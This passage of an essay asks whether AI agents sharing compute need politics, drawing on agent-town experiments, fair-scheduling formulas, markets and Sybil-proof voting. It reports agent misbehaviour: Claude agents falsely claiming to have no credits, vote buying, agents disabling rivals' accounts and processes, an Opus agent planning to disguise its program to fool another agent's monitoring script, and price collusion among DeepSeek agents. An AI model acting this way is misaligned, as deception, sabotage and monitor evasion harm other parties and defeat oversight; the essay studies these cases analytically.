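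The Claude agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98% of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI calls this a rubber stamp. The agents' instructions had warned them not to "simply vote 'for' everything", so the instructions don't explain the result. The agents were ten copies of one model, and they may have had similar ideas of a good proposal. In that case the votes recorded an agreement that already existed, and the town hall's work was closer to administration than to politics.

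The agents did have conflicting interests outside the town hall. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) checked the agents' statements against records of each agent's credits. They confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent falsely claimed to have no credits when asking others for some, more than in any other town. A count of votes and crimes would not have included these false claims.

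Agents also tried to trade votes. Those in the Grok town made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes, but Akkil and colleagues could confirm only two completed deals across all five towns. In one, two agents exchanged votes. In the other, an agent took credits for its vote but later denounced the deal and returned the credits.

The company also concludes, on thin evidence, that safe agents can pick up bad habits from their neighbours. Its evidence is that Claude agents committed no crimes in their own town, while the two in the mixed town committed three in 8,168 actions. Neighbours seem to have improved Grok agents' behaviour more than they worsened Claude agents', since crimes fell from 4.6% of Grok agents' actions in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. The totals are also uncertain, because the company's account gives 352 crimes for the mixed town and the paper's breakdown by agent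 adds up to 237.

### Institutions on request or from need

Agents might hold votes and write constitutions because they need to settle something, or because somebody has asked them to act as citizens. In Emergence World they were asked to, through prompts that listed taking part in town-hall debates as a civic duty. Agents also needed "influence", which they could gain by getting proposals accepted, and the agent in charge of resources was told to push for taxes, bounties and redistribution. The town already had a constitution when the agents arrived, so its 32 new articles don't show that the agents would have invented one.

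A request was not enough to produce politics either. The GPT-5-mini agents had the same prompts and never voted.

One episode in the mixed town does look like a response to a real shortage of members. After most of the agents had died, the survivors approved a proposal to create a new one called Lux. Lux never appeared, but the town hall's records marked the proposal as implemented, and the survivors acted as if it were true. They spent days preparing a welcome protocol and published a letter to Lux. In the other towns, where either everyone or nobody had survived, Akkil and colleagues found no serious effort to recruit agents.

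In every round, Rehm's agents also received an invitation to legislate and a list of what a law could change, including each agent's membership. Even under abundance, 14% of their bills could remove someone. Some of those groups may have overfished their lakes and created a shortage, but others probably used this power because it was on the list.

The experimenter had supplied the legislature, and the instructions for writing laws were the same each time, but the agents' needs still affected what they proposed. The share of bills that could remove a member rose to 23% under fatal scarcity and fell to 6% when the treasury had fish in it.

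A better test would give agents a resource to share and only a way to exchange messages and write programs, with no legislature and no mention of laws, votes or leaders. If they built lasting rules when supplies were short but not when they were plentiful, need would be the better explanation. The three agents that rewrote one program in different languages came closer to this test, since nobody had told them to hold a contest or make a truce. They had still learned from human writing what contests and truces are, but they used them to settle a dispute of their own.

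## Whether an owner, a scheduler or a market could replace politics

Agents that share a cluster don't have to vote. Whoever runs the machines can give them orders, a scheduling program can divide the resources by a formula, or the agents can buy the computing hours they need. If one of these methods worked well enough, agents with different goals could work side by side without making any political decisions of their own.

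### An owner who gives the orders

Suppose one company runs fifty agents. It wrote their instructions, can read their logs, and can stop any of them. Two agents may need the same GPU-hours, but neither has a right to them that the company must respect. Once the company has ranked the two tasks, dividing the hours is an administrative task. The owner needs only agents that accept a change of instructions, which is a weaker requirement than in Shulman's superorganisms, which depended on copies that would sacrifice themselves for the group.

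*Multi-Agent AI Systems Are Organizations*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, supports this view. It sorts a catalogue of failures, drawn from 1,642 records of AI systems at work, almost perfectly into the problems that any organisation with a goal must solve. If that is right, a badly behaved team of agents needs better management.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, tested what management can achieve. They asked Claude models to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A single agent wrote the program in some runs, while in others a project manager divided the work among eight coders, all running on the same model. The instructions set two goals, to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost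 $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so catching 95% of cases meant treating at least 27 people, which would cost an average of at least $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat only 14 people and would miss at least half the cases.

Teams caught fewer cases than single agents. The gap was about 59 percentage points with Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, but 5 points or less with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.1. The table gives estimates across all five.

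| Arrangement | Gain over the plain team in the share of sepsis cases caught | Part of the gain explained by testing, noticing harm and trying to fix it |
|---|---|---|
| One agent working alone | 24 points | 84% |
| Team with a group chat | 13 points (could be chance) | 74% |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 points | 76% |
| Team with a safety specification | 15 points | 6% |
| Team with both | 32 points | 62% |

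The safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole system, with permission to change any file. The specification was a document in which the manager set out the safety requirements before dividing the work. In the plain teams, coders kept to their own modules and often ignored dangers outside them or left them to somebody else. Appointing a lead largely solved this problem. The specification seems to have helped by making each coder more cautious, though it did not make teams test more. Agents' reviews of one another's work were unreliable, even when the agents had instructions to look for safety problems.

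An owner can therefore make a team behave more responsibly without bargaining or voting among its members. But these agents all had the same two goals, so the lead never had to overrule a rival. Those goals conflicted, and appointing a safety lead led the team to favour one of them. A budget lead might have led the program to treat 14 patients instead of 27.

The owner must decide what matters most, and owners are usually groups of people who disagree. The Los Angeles Times article *Inside the AI compute crunch driving Google researchers to quit* (2026) reports that Google's researchers compete with its search and cloud units for the company's own chips. Andrew Dai, then at Google, found that the company's Gemini model could not tell from photographs who was winning a board game. He concluded that Google would never allot enough compute to work on the problem, and left. Google said it has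 a rigorous process for directing compute to "the most important priorities". Its managers can follow that process and still disagree about which priorities are most important.

Replacing Google's researchers with obedient agents would not end this dispute, since the heads of research, search and cloud would all still want the chips. A defender of ownership can accept that, and may even prefer it, because the politics would then stay among people who can be held accountable for their decisions.

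It is harder for people to settle agents' conflicts themselves when the agents work quickly. Suppose a company's agents run into 600 conflicts an hour that their instructions don't settle. A manager who spends five minutes on each can rule on only 12 of them. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues expect in *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) that real-time human oversight will often be impossible for this reason. The company could write general rules, or appoint an agent to decide the other 588 cases. That agent is only an administrator as long as the company's priorities cover the case. When they don't, it has to choose between two departments, and its ruling binds both.

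When agents have different owners, nobody has the authority to rank their tasks. The bank can't order the studio's agent to stop. A court can decide afterwards who must pay for any harm, but the law is unclear when agents from several developers have combined without a person's approval. Anita Srinivasan (2026), in an article for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, asks legislators to settle who is liable in such cases. They could make each developer liable for the whole harm, divide liability among the developers by fault, or presume that the developer whose agent directed the others is mainly responsible.

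The company that owns the cluster can set terms for the bank, the laboratory and the studio that use it. But it has no particular view on whether a medicine matters more than a film, so it needs a rule that customers with very different purposes can accept.

### A scheduler that applies a formula

Many schedulers use a rule called max-min fairness. Every user gets an equal share, and whatever one user doesn't want goes to the others in equal parts. If three users share a processor and one wants only 20% of its time, the others get 40% each.

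Most jobs also need memory, in varying proportions. *Dominant Resource Fairness* (Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues, 2011) extends the rule to several resources. A user's dominant resource is the one its tasks need most of, as a fraction of the total supply. The scheduler gives each user the same share of its own dominant resource.

Suppose a cluster has 9 processors and 18 GB of memory. Each of agent A's tasks needs 1 processor and 4 GB, and each of agent B's needs 3 processors and 1 GB. Each of A's tasks uses a ninth of the processors but two-ninths of the memory, so memory is A's dominant resource. Each of B's tasks uses a third of the processors and an eighteenth of the memory, so processors are B's dominant resource. The scheduler always starts the next task for whichever agent has the smaller share of its dominant resource.

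| Step | Agent that starts a task | A's share of memory | B's share of processors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2/9 | 0 |
| 2 | B | 2/9 | 3/9 |
| 3 | A | 4/9 | 3/9 |
| 4 | B | 4/9 | 6/9 |
| 5 | A | 6/9 | 6/9 |

All nine processors are now busy. A runs 3 tasks and B runs 2, and each holds two-thirds of the resource it uses most. If each had received half the cluster, A could have run only 2.25 tasks and B 1.5, counting partial tasks.

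Neither agent can gain by lying about its needs. If A claims to need only half a processor per task, the scheduler gives it 80% of the memory but only 1.8 processors, enough to run 1.8 tasks. If A claims to need two processors per task, each agent's dominant share falls to one-half and A can run 2.25 tasks.

The same reasoning covers every possible lie. If a lie doesn't raise the agents' common dominant share, the liar gets no more than before of the resource it needs most. If it does, the other agent gets more of everything, including whichever resource had run out, so less of that resource is left for the liar.

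Users do exploit weaker rules. In slides presenting the method, Ghodsi and colleagues mention a search company that gave dedicated machines to users who could keep them busy for a set share of the time, such as 80%. Some users ran pointless loops to reach the target.

Dominant resource fairness makes the value judgement that users have equal claims however useful their work is. If A tests medicines and B resizes holiday photographs, each still gets two-thirds of its dominant resource. The operator can weight users differently, perhaps by how much equipment each contributed, but that requires another judgement about what earns a larger share.

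The operator must also decide who counts as a user. If A registers as two users, its total rises from 3 tasks to about 4.2, while B's falls from 2 to about 1.4. The proof that users can't gain by lying covers false statements about their needs, but not false identities.

Equal shares can also reduce total output. Suppose one user needs only processors, another needs only memory, and 98 others need both in equal proportion. The rule gives each user about 1% of its dominant resource, and these shares add up to about 1. Giving all the processors to the first user and all the memory to the second would double the sum to 2 but leave the other 98 users with nothing. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, proved that with m resources the total can fall to roughly 1/m of the highest possible. They also proved that any rule has this weakness if it ensures that nobody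 gains by lying about their needs, that everyone gets at least what an equal split would give, or that nobody prefers another user's share.

Tasks that users can't divide cause more trouble. If the bank, the laboratory and the studio each have a job that is worthless without its full 60 hours, an equal split of 90 hours finishes none of them. Finishing one job leaves the other two agents wishing they had the share of the agent whose job was finished. For tasks like these, Parkes and colleagues proved that no rule can at once be Pareto-optimal, reward honesty and guarantee every user at least what an equal split would give.

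Specialists disagree about which rule is best. Bonald and Roberts (2014), in *Enhanced Cluster Computing Performance*, prefer proportional fairness, which maximises the product of the users' outputs, as Nash's bargaining solution does. They argue that protection against lying matters little when jobs arrive and finish at random. On the cluster with 9 processors, their rule would let A run about 4.1 tasks and B about 1.6. A would therefore prefer their rule and B dominant resource fairness, even though both fully understand the two rules.

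### A market in processor time

Neither formula accounts for how urgently a user needs its share, but a price can. Miller and Drexler (1988), in *Markets and Computation*, proposed that programs buy processor time and storage from the owners of the machines and pass the cost on to the programs or people they serve. They relied on Hayek's argument against central planning, which a shared memory weakens. But a price also gives an agent a reason to release hours it doesn't much need.

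Miller and Drexler expected programs to trade over some things but not everything, because negotiating over a tiny task can use more computing than the task itself. They predicted "islands of central direction in a sea of trade". An owner who manages fifty agents and buys hours for them on a market would fit that description.

A companion paper, *Incentive Engineering for Computational Resource Management* (Drexler and Miller, 1988), describes how to auction short slices of processor time. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, so a program does best to bid what the slice is worth to it. Suppose a slice is worth 5 cents to a program and the next-highest bid is 3 cents. The program pays 3 cents whether it bids 5 or 4, but a bid of 4 would lose the slice if a rival had bid 4.5.

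A waiting program isn't running, however, so it can't raise its bid when the price goes up. Drexler and Miller solved this by letting bids rise automatically, at a rate the program chooses when it joins the queue. A program with enough money will then eventually run.

Agents need an income before they can bid. *Economic Markets as a Means of Open Mobile-Agent Systems*, a later paper on software that moves between computers, proposes returning the host computers' revenue to users, who could spend it on launching more agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user the same amount of a virtual currency, which the user's agents can spend on compute, data or a place in a queue. They take this idea from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered an auction fair if nobody ended up preferring another person's purchases and unspent money to their own.

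Suppose the bank, the laboratory and the studio each receive 300 credits to spend on 90 GPU-hours on each of two nights, and all three can use as many hours as they get. The studio's film is due in the morning, so only tonight's hours help it. The other two don't mind which night they work. If the agents split each night equally, the studio gets 30 useful hours and the others get 60 each. In an auction, the bank and the laboratory will move their bids to whichever night is cheaper, so the price settles at 5 credits an hour on both. Each agent buys 60 hours, with all of the studio's tonight. Compared with the equal split, the studio gains 30 useful hours and the others lose none, and the result passes Dworkin's test.

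The auction would work just as well if the bank started with 600 credits and the others with 150 each. The price would still be 5 credits, but the bank would get 120 hours and the others 30 each. As with Hanson's contracts among copies, trade can't show which starting point is right.

Equal budgets are not neutral, because someone has to decide whether to give one to each person or to each organisation. If the bank has a million customers and the studio has forty employees, a budget for each person gives the bank nearly everything, while a budget for each organisation treats them alike. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that some agents will represent individuals and others organisations. To stop people from collecting several budgets under false names, they also want safeguards such as iris scans or systems in which verified people vouch for one another. Even with equal budgets, more capable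 agents may bid better, and people without agents would need some other way to take part.

### Shared goods and collusion

Markets have more difficulty with things that many agents use together. Suppose three agents rely on a stored dataset that costs 6 credits a night to keep, and each gets 4 credits' worth of use from it. The total benefit is 12 credits, so the dataset is worth keeping. But each agent would like the other two to pay the rent, and if all three wait, the landlord deletes the dataset. Drexler and Miller noticed this problem in their own scheme, asking "why should a client pay, if others will do so instead?"

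A contract could require all three agents to pay 2 credits or lose the dataset, and software could enforce it. That might work for three, but with three hundred, some would refuse to sign and expect the rest to pay anyway. If the group charges everyone who benefits, including those who refused, it is collecting a tax.

Agents could also auction a decision that binds everyone, such as how long the customer-service program should keep its records of customers' conversations. The fraud team and the privacy office would bid, and the one with more money would win. But the two offices disagree partly about whether money should decide this. Tomašev and colleagues would also like to steer agent markets towards public goals, such as dealing with climate change, but they assume that social and democratic processes have already chosen those goals.

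Sellers may also keep prices high without discussing it. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, had agents based on the DeepSeek-R1 model set prices in a simulated market. They made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents with the same data | 22% |
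| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less market data | 7% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In theory, patient sellers keep prices high for the same reason that patient agents hold back in the job queue. A shared memory that exposes price cuts could therefore help sellers overcharge. Copies of one model with the same information and similar goals nearly meet the conditions in the first row. Using a larger and a smaller model made little difference, and prices were still 21% too high. Adding sellers eventually lowered prices, though three agents colluded more profitably than two.

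Outside enforcement can also help. *Institutional AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents repeatedly chose how much of a product to supply. Severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6% when an external system applied the rules. Prohibiting collusion in the agents' prompts brought no reliable improvement. A market that depends on such a system needs someone to decide what counts as collusion and how heavily to penalize it, and the sellers have reason to oppose strict rules.

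### Institutions designed from outside

The broader framework behind that experiment, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), goes further and argues that well-chosen penalties can make obeying the rules each agent's best choice, whatever the agent prefers. In the job queue, flooding gains an agent at most 2 jobs a night, so a fine of 3 jobs would be enough to stop it if every breach were caught. If the monitor catches only half of all breaches, the fine must be more than 4 jobs. The agents don't need to share a goal, but they must be unable to fool the monitor and must care about the penalty.

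Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues argue that compute, databases and shared code form "artificial commons", which well-behaved agents can still ruin together (*Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a 2026 position paper from a workshop at the International Conference on Machine Learning). They want researchers to test a model inside the institution it will work in, while varying the resources, the mix of agents and the method of enforcement.

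The paper also says sanctions need to be understandable, legitimate, proportionate and reversible. If a scheduler fines the laboratory's agent for leaving 20 hours unused when a power failure was to blame, the agent needs a way to have the fine cancelled, and somebody has to judge its appeal. Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, likewise includes accountable authority, criticism and correction, and human direction among seven principles for such institutions. Both papers set out research programmes, so they don't yet show which designs work.

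Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues add that even if AI systems become able to design and run these institutions, people should have a say in the values built into them for as long as people bear the consequences. They are therefore calling for human politics about how agents live together.

By the definition given at the start, a rule imposed on agents from outside still counts as politics if they disagree about it. The safety lead's role in the sepsis experiment was closer to administration, because everyone on the team had the same goals. Penalties that work whatever the agents prefer bind them without resolving their disagreement. An owner could sometimes resolve it by rewriting its agents' goals so that they no longer conflict, but the company that runs a cluster can't change the goals of its customers' agents.

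That company could reply that its customers chose the cluster and agreed to its rules, so it has a contract with them and does not govern them. This reply is good if customers can easily move their jobs elsewhere, but weaker when other providers have little capacity to sell, as InfoQ reported of Amazon.

Suppose A and B can't use any other cluster. A will object to dominant resource fairness and B to proportional fairness, but the company has to choose one rule for both of them. A program can then divide the cluster every night without anyone's approval, but choosing or changing the rule is a political decision.

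## Where human political theory fits machines badly

Nearly all political theory was written about people, who sleep, die, and can't copy themselves to gain votes before an election. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made it easier to see which parts of political theory depend on such facts. In *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law*, he assumes only that people want to survive alongside one another, then derives the minimum content of a workable legal order from five facts about them. Some of these facts also appear among Rawls's circumstances of justice.

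| Fact about people | What Hart derives from it |
|---|---|
| Anyone can hurt or kill anyone else. | Rules against violence |
| Nobody is strong enough to dominate the rest for long without help. | Mutual restraint and compromise |
| People care about others, but only within limits. | Rules of restraint that are both necessary and possible |
| Food, clothes and shelter are scarce. | Some form of property, then contracts and promises |
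| Many people misjudge their long-term interests or give in to temptation. | Organised detection and punishment |

Hart stressed that these facts could have been otherwise, so the list can also serve as a test for beings of another kind.

### Hart's five facts applied to agents

In *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, Hart (1958) imagined people with impenetrable shells, like giant land crabs, to show why rules against violence depend on vulnerability. Agents isolated from one another on separate machines are in much the same position, but agents on a shared machine can attack each other. In Anthropic's test with three target languages, some agents disabled the others' accounts or ran scripts that repeatedly found and stopped their processes. Such agents need a rule against attack, though it would protect accounts and running work instead of bodies. An operator can sometimes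 make the rule unnecessary by isolating the agents from one another.

Approximate equality is less secure among agents than among people. Hart observed that even the strongest person must sleep. Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* (1651) that the weakest can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others. Since nobody is safe, everyone, including the strongest, has a reason to give up the right to take whatever they can, provided that the others do the same.

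Suppose three agents can share 90 GPU-hours equally or fight over them, and a fight uses up 15 hours. If each has the same chance of winning the rest, each can expect 25 hours from a fight, so all three prefer the equal split. Now suppose one agent has administrator rights and a 90% chance of winning, while the others have 5% each. The strong agent can expect 67.5 hours from a fight, and the others 3.75 each. The strong agent will reject an equal split, but all three would prefer a division of 70, 10 and 10 to a fight. Hart expected a similar result among very unequal people: the weak would submit to the strong on the best terms they could get.

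People are equal by nature, but equality among agents usually depends on settings that somebody else controls. An operator can make agents equal by giving none of them administrator rights. Without that equality, a stronger agent doesn't need to sleep, and it can make a small advantage permanent with one command that locks the others out. The strongest agent then no longer finds mutual restraint appealing, and the others can't punish it.

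Hart thought that angels would not need rules of restraint, and that devils who did not care what happened to them could not have any. People fall between these extremes, but training and prompts can put an agent almost anywhere on the scale. In Rehm's fishery, a short note could largely decide whether agents accepted their own removal. Agents as devoted to their group as the members of Shulman's superorganisms would need few such rules. An agent that wants only to finish one task, and doesn't mind being deleted afterwards, has no malice towards anyone, but threats to delete it after the task won't deter it.

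Agents face scarcity almost as people do. Hart explained property partly by the time crops need to grow, since nobody can farm a field that others may strip at any moment. Similarly, a 60-hour simulation needs processors that nobody will seize before it finishes. But this argument gives agents no reason to treat a stored fact as property.

A shared memory can help agents understand their long-term interests, but they may still fail to act on that understanding, as did the GPT-4o-mini groups that emptied their pool. Hart argues that punishment serves to assure people who would obey anyway that they won't lose out to those who wouldn't. Software can sometimes give that assurance by making it impossible to break the rules, as it did when it carried out the fishery's laws. Police and much of the work of courts are then no longer needed, but a legislature still is, because somebody has to decide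 what the software will enforce.

Beyond the list of five, Hart also pointed out that law and morality depend on our being able to recognise each other as the same individuals over long periods, which we can do only because our bodies don't change too quickly or erratically. Debts, punishments and votes all assume this continuity. But Anthropic notes that an agent "can be forked or repurposed at will". Forking an agent means starting a copy that then runs separately.

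### One agent with six votes

Suppose five agents have one vote each. One of them makes five copies of itself that share its goals. It now controls six votes out of ten and wins every majority vote. If the other four respond by making five copies each, every agent again has a fifth of the votes, but the election takes six times as much compute. If one agent has enough compute to run more copies than any other, it has the most votes. The copies need to exist only while the votes are being counted.

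An agent may not have to run the copies if it can register under several names. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, analysed this problem in networks that keep data safe by storing it on several computers. Five backups give little protection if one machine holds them all under five names. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, such attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions, one of which is that all participants have equal resources.

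*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how an AI agent could carry out the attack by creating four identities and using three of them to praise the fourth, giving it a false reputation. The report also cites security researchers who traced the more than 1.5 million agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to only about 17,000 people, or roughly 88 agents per person. The number of accounts is therefore a poor guide to the number of independent parties. Running many agents is not itself deceptive, however, so the figure doesn't show how many people were trying to mislead anyone.

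A voting rule is false-name-proof if nobody ever gains by casting extra votes under other names. Majority rule fails this test. In *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, Wagman and Conitzer (2008) looked for the best false-name-proof rule for choosing between two options, among rules that treat both options alike and never make a voter worse off for taking part. If extra votes take no money or effort to cast, the best such rule chooses an option that gets every vote and otherwise tosses a coin, even when the vote is 100 to 1.

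*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows why it is so hard to do better. Suppose an agent submits the same ballot twice. If the rule never rewards duplicates, the agent must like the result with one ballot at least as much as the result with two. If the rule never penalises taking part, the reverse must also be true. Assuming that agents are never indifferent between options, the two results must then be the same. So the result can depend on which ballots are submitted but not on how many there are of each. If some ballots favour Python and others favour Rust, a rule that treats the languages alike can choose between them only by chance.

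A group can avoid the coin toss by treating the options differently. For example, it might keep Python unless every ballot favours Rust. An agent that has copied itself to get six votes can then block the change, but it could have done so with one vote. Requiring unanimous consent therefore protects against copying, though it may have other drawbacks.

Making extra votes costly also helps. Wagman and Conitzer measure the cost of an extra vote, c, as a fraction of what winning is worth to a voter. When both options have some support, their rule gives the leading option a probability of

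1/2 + c × (its lead in votes),

up to a maximum of 1. Take the agent that disagrees with the other four, and let c be 0.15. With one vote against four, it has a 5% chance of winning. With six against four, its chance is 80%. The five extra votes add 75 percentage points and cost five times 0.15, or 0.75, so it gains nothing by buying them.

With a fixed cost, this rule almost always chooses the majority's favourite in a large group, because the lead is usually large too. But copying software can cost very little. If c is only 0.001, the four agents' option has just a 50.3% chance of beating the fifth agent's. Agents could also share the cost of extra votes. If the vote is tied at two each and c is again 0.15, two allies could split the cost of one more vote, each paying 0.075 to raise their option's chance by 15 percentage points. Wagman and Conitzer found a rule that resists such alliances,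 but it often goes against the majority, even in very large groups.

### What to count instead of agents

The group could give votes to something harder to copy than an agent. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest that whoever makes copies of themselves might have to share one vote with them, so an original and five copies would get a sixth of a vote each. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) mentions other ways to tell agents apart, such as recognising the model an agent runs on, having its operator vouch for it, or requiring a deposit.

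To see whom each method favours, suppose the five original agents work for four principals. The bank, the laboratory and the studio have one agent each, and a hospital has two. The bank's agent then makes five copies. The bank pays for 30% of the cluster's compute, the laboratory for 10%, the studio for 50% and the hospital for 10%. The hospital's agents run on one model and all the others run on another.

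| One vote for each | Bank | Laboratory | Studio | Hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running agent | 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Original agent, shared with its copies | 20% | 20% | 20% | 40% |
| Principal | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Unit of compute paid for | 30% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Model, shared equally among its users | 17% | 17% | 17% | 50% |

The bank does best if the group counts running agents, the laboratory if it counts principals, the studio if it counts compute, and the hospital if it counts models. All four may know these figures and still disagree about how to count. They can't settle the question by voting, because they would first have to agree on how to count the votes.

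Counting principals best fits the idea that agents act for somebody else. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes a system that distinguishes agents from the people responsible for them, so that many copies of one agent can't pass as independent parties. *Bit-politeia* (2026), a design for an online community, requires each resident to act through one exclusive agent. But the agent is meant to serve as the resident's "AI Superego" and may disregard opinions that it finds irrational or contrary to the community's core objectives, so having one agent per person doesn't ensure that the person's own view is counted. Organisations are a further problem, because a company could be counted more than once by registering subsidiaries.

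Votes based on compute are hard to fake, because an agent can't claim processors it doesn't have. But they favour whoever already has a lot of the resource the group is dividing, and the studio could use its votes to get still more.

Giving one vote to each lineage, meaning all agents descended from the same agent or model, stops a thousand near-identical agents from outvoting everyone else. But it also forces rivals to share a vote if they bought the same model, and one of them could get around this by retraining its agent slightly and calling the result a new model. Giving one vote to each original agent has a similar weakness. The "originals" were themselves copies of one saved model, so somebody has to choose the date from which new copies stop earning votes. A shared vote also becomes harder to justify if two copies work apart for a year and come to want different things.

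*How to Count AIs* (2026) tries to avoid such questions in the law of liability. It proposes the A-corp, a kind of company that AI systems would manage and could use to hold property. The law would attribute an action to an A-corp if the company's secure records showed that it had authorised the action. Nobody would need to know how many AIs were inside or what they wanted, since the AIs would have their own reasons to be careful about whom they let control their property. This suits a court that needs to know who pays for damage. But a group that gave each A-corp a vote would have to stop agents from founding more of them, and requiring a minimum amount of property would again give votes to wealth.

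### Digital minds with very strong claims

So far the copies have mattered only as a way to win votes, but Shulman and Bostrom consider digital minds whose interests matter in their own right. They call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being, and describe several ways a digital mind could be one. It might run thousands of times faster than a brain and so fit thousands of years of experience into one year. It might feel intense pleasure without getting bored. Its designers might also give it a preference that is very easy to satisfy, such as a preference that at least fourteen stars exist.

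A digital mind might need very little energy to live on. If the energy that supports one person for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 months of life instead of one. That would be a strong argument for giving the energy to the digital minds when there isn't enough for everybody.

Ordinary political principles lead to the same difficulty. Suppose a state spends $10 million a month on a basic income of $1,000 for each of its 10,000 people. If 990,000 digital minds become eligible, the same budget pays each recipient only $10. That may be enough for the digital minds, but people can't live on it. If everyone had one vote, the digital minds would also have 99% of the votes. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a state can't keep equal welfare payments, political equality and unlimited freedom to reproduce without sacrificing its human members.

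Shulman and Bostrom judge a proposed restriction by asking whether it would be acceptable for people in the same circumstances. If people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, states would probably limit births or require parents to post a bond for each child's support. A limit on copying machine minds therefore need not reflect prejudice against them. Shulman and Bostrom reject such prejudice and hold that two minds with the same functions and conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of.

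A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, criticizes the paper for conflating two claims: that one digital mind might benefit more from a resource than any person could, and that a great many minds might outweigh people only when added together. The distinction is important, but large numbers alone are enough to cause the problem for the basic income, because there would be 990,000 new claimants even if no mind could count for more than a person.

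Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise that gives 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to people. Someone who cares only about total well-being would find this about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. People might find it more than 90% as good as keeping everything, because they expect digital minds to create enormous wealth. The compromise has the same weakness as Fearon's bargains between powers whose relative strength is about to change. Once digital minds outnumbered and outpaced people, they could take the remaining 0.01%. As a safeguard, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a large majority of digital minds that want to keep the agreement.

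### Deletion, edited goals and readable code

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) accept that human norms won't always suit digital minds. A critic's *Comment on “Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society”* argues that their proposals are still too close to human norms, as if Bostrom and Shulman were adapting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights without noticing that its basic concepts, such as death, no longer apply.

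Hobbes named fear of death first among the passions that incline people to peace. An agent that expects its principal to restore it from a backup has less reason to fear a fight. If the backup is an hour old, a deleted agent can start again having lost an hour of work, though it may lose much more if the job had a deadline or the attacker also deletes the backup. In the example with 90 GPU-hours, an agent that loses the fight may lose only some processor time.

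It is also harder to punish the agent responsible. Suppose the bank's agent starts a copy that floods the job queue and then shuts down. Nobody can fine the copy, and the original can truthfully say it sent no requests. A penalty would have to fall on the bank or on every agent descended from the same original. Even so, agents in Rehm's fishery usually voted down laws that would remove them, perhaps because they had learned from human writing how people regard death.

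If AI agents can be harmed, deleting one matters morally even when a backup exists. Shulman and Bostrom expect economic pressure to favour frequently replacing digital minds with newer versions. A replacement uses the same hardware but doesn't continue the old mind's life, so many digital minds might die young though they could have lived very long.

The ability to edit goals threatens politics in a different way. When people lose a vote three to two, they still disagree, and they may persuade somebody and win next time. The majority therefore has a reason to listen to them. If agents held the same vote, whoever controls the software could edit the two losers until they agreed. Every later vote would be unanimous, but that would not be evidence that the decision was right or that anybody had consented to it. Free speech and protection for an opposition have little value to agents whose rulers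 can remove the opposition's opinions directly.

Shulman and Bostrom ask whether designers may give new digital minds preferences that ensure the minds will consent to human privileges. They compare this with genetically engineering children to hold certain values, which many people would find objectionable. But they argue that a programmer has to give a digital mind some preferences, since there is no natural default, and that a well-designed mind might lack the hidden desires that could make an engineered person miserable.

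Neither point does much to justify editing an agent that already disagrees. Such an agent has a default, the goals it held before any editing, and the editor would be changing them because of how it voted. A principal has a better justification for rewriting its own agent's instructions, because that agent was supposed to speak for the principal. The studio has no similar justification for rewriting the laboratory's agent.

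People rely on reputation, oaths and long acquaintance to trust each other because they can't inspect one another's minds. Agents in a program equilibrium can read each other's code instead, but this works only if the code they read is the code that is running. In the contest over languages, an Opus 4.6 agent planned to have its Rust program identify itself as the TypeScript version so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring script would leave it alone. Someone therefore has to certify which program is running, and the agents have to trust the certifier.

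Readability can also make agents' votes easier to buy or coerce. A secret ballot protects human voters partly because they can't prove their vote to someone who bribes or threatens them. An agent with an open record can do so easily. A group might therefore want its agents' general rules to be public and their ballots secret, but this is harder to arrange if an agent's vote follows directly from its rules.

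### Whether agents can have politics at all

The deepest objection to applying political theory to agents is that they have no interests of their own. If a heater is set to 24 degrees and an air conditioner in the same room to 18, the two machines will work against each other. Nobody would say that the machines have a political dispute, though the two office workers who chose the settings may well have one. On this view, the agents of the bank, the laboratory and the studio also just pursue goals set by their principals, so the principals are the real parties and talk of the agents' politics is a metaphor.

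The objection has a lot in its favour. The studio's agent asks for GPU-hours tonight because the studio told it to finish a film, and it would stop asking if the studio cancelled the job. If it fails, the agent may be no worse off. Treating the demands as the agent's own can also let people avoid responsibility, since the studio could pass off a decision it should answer for as something its agent wanted.

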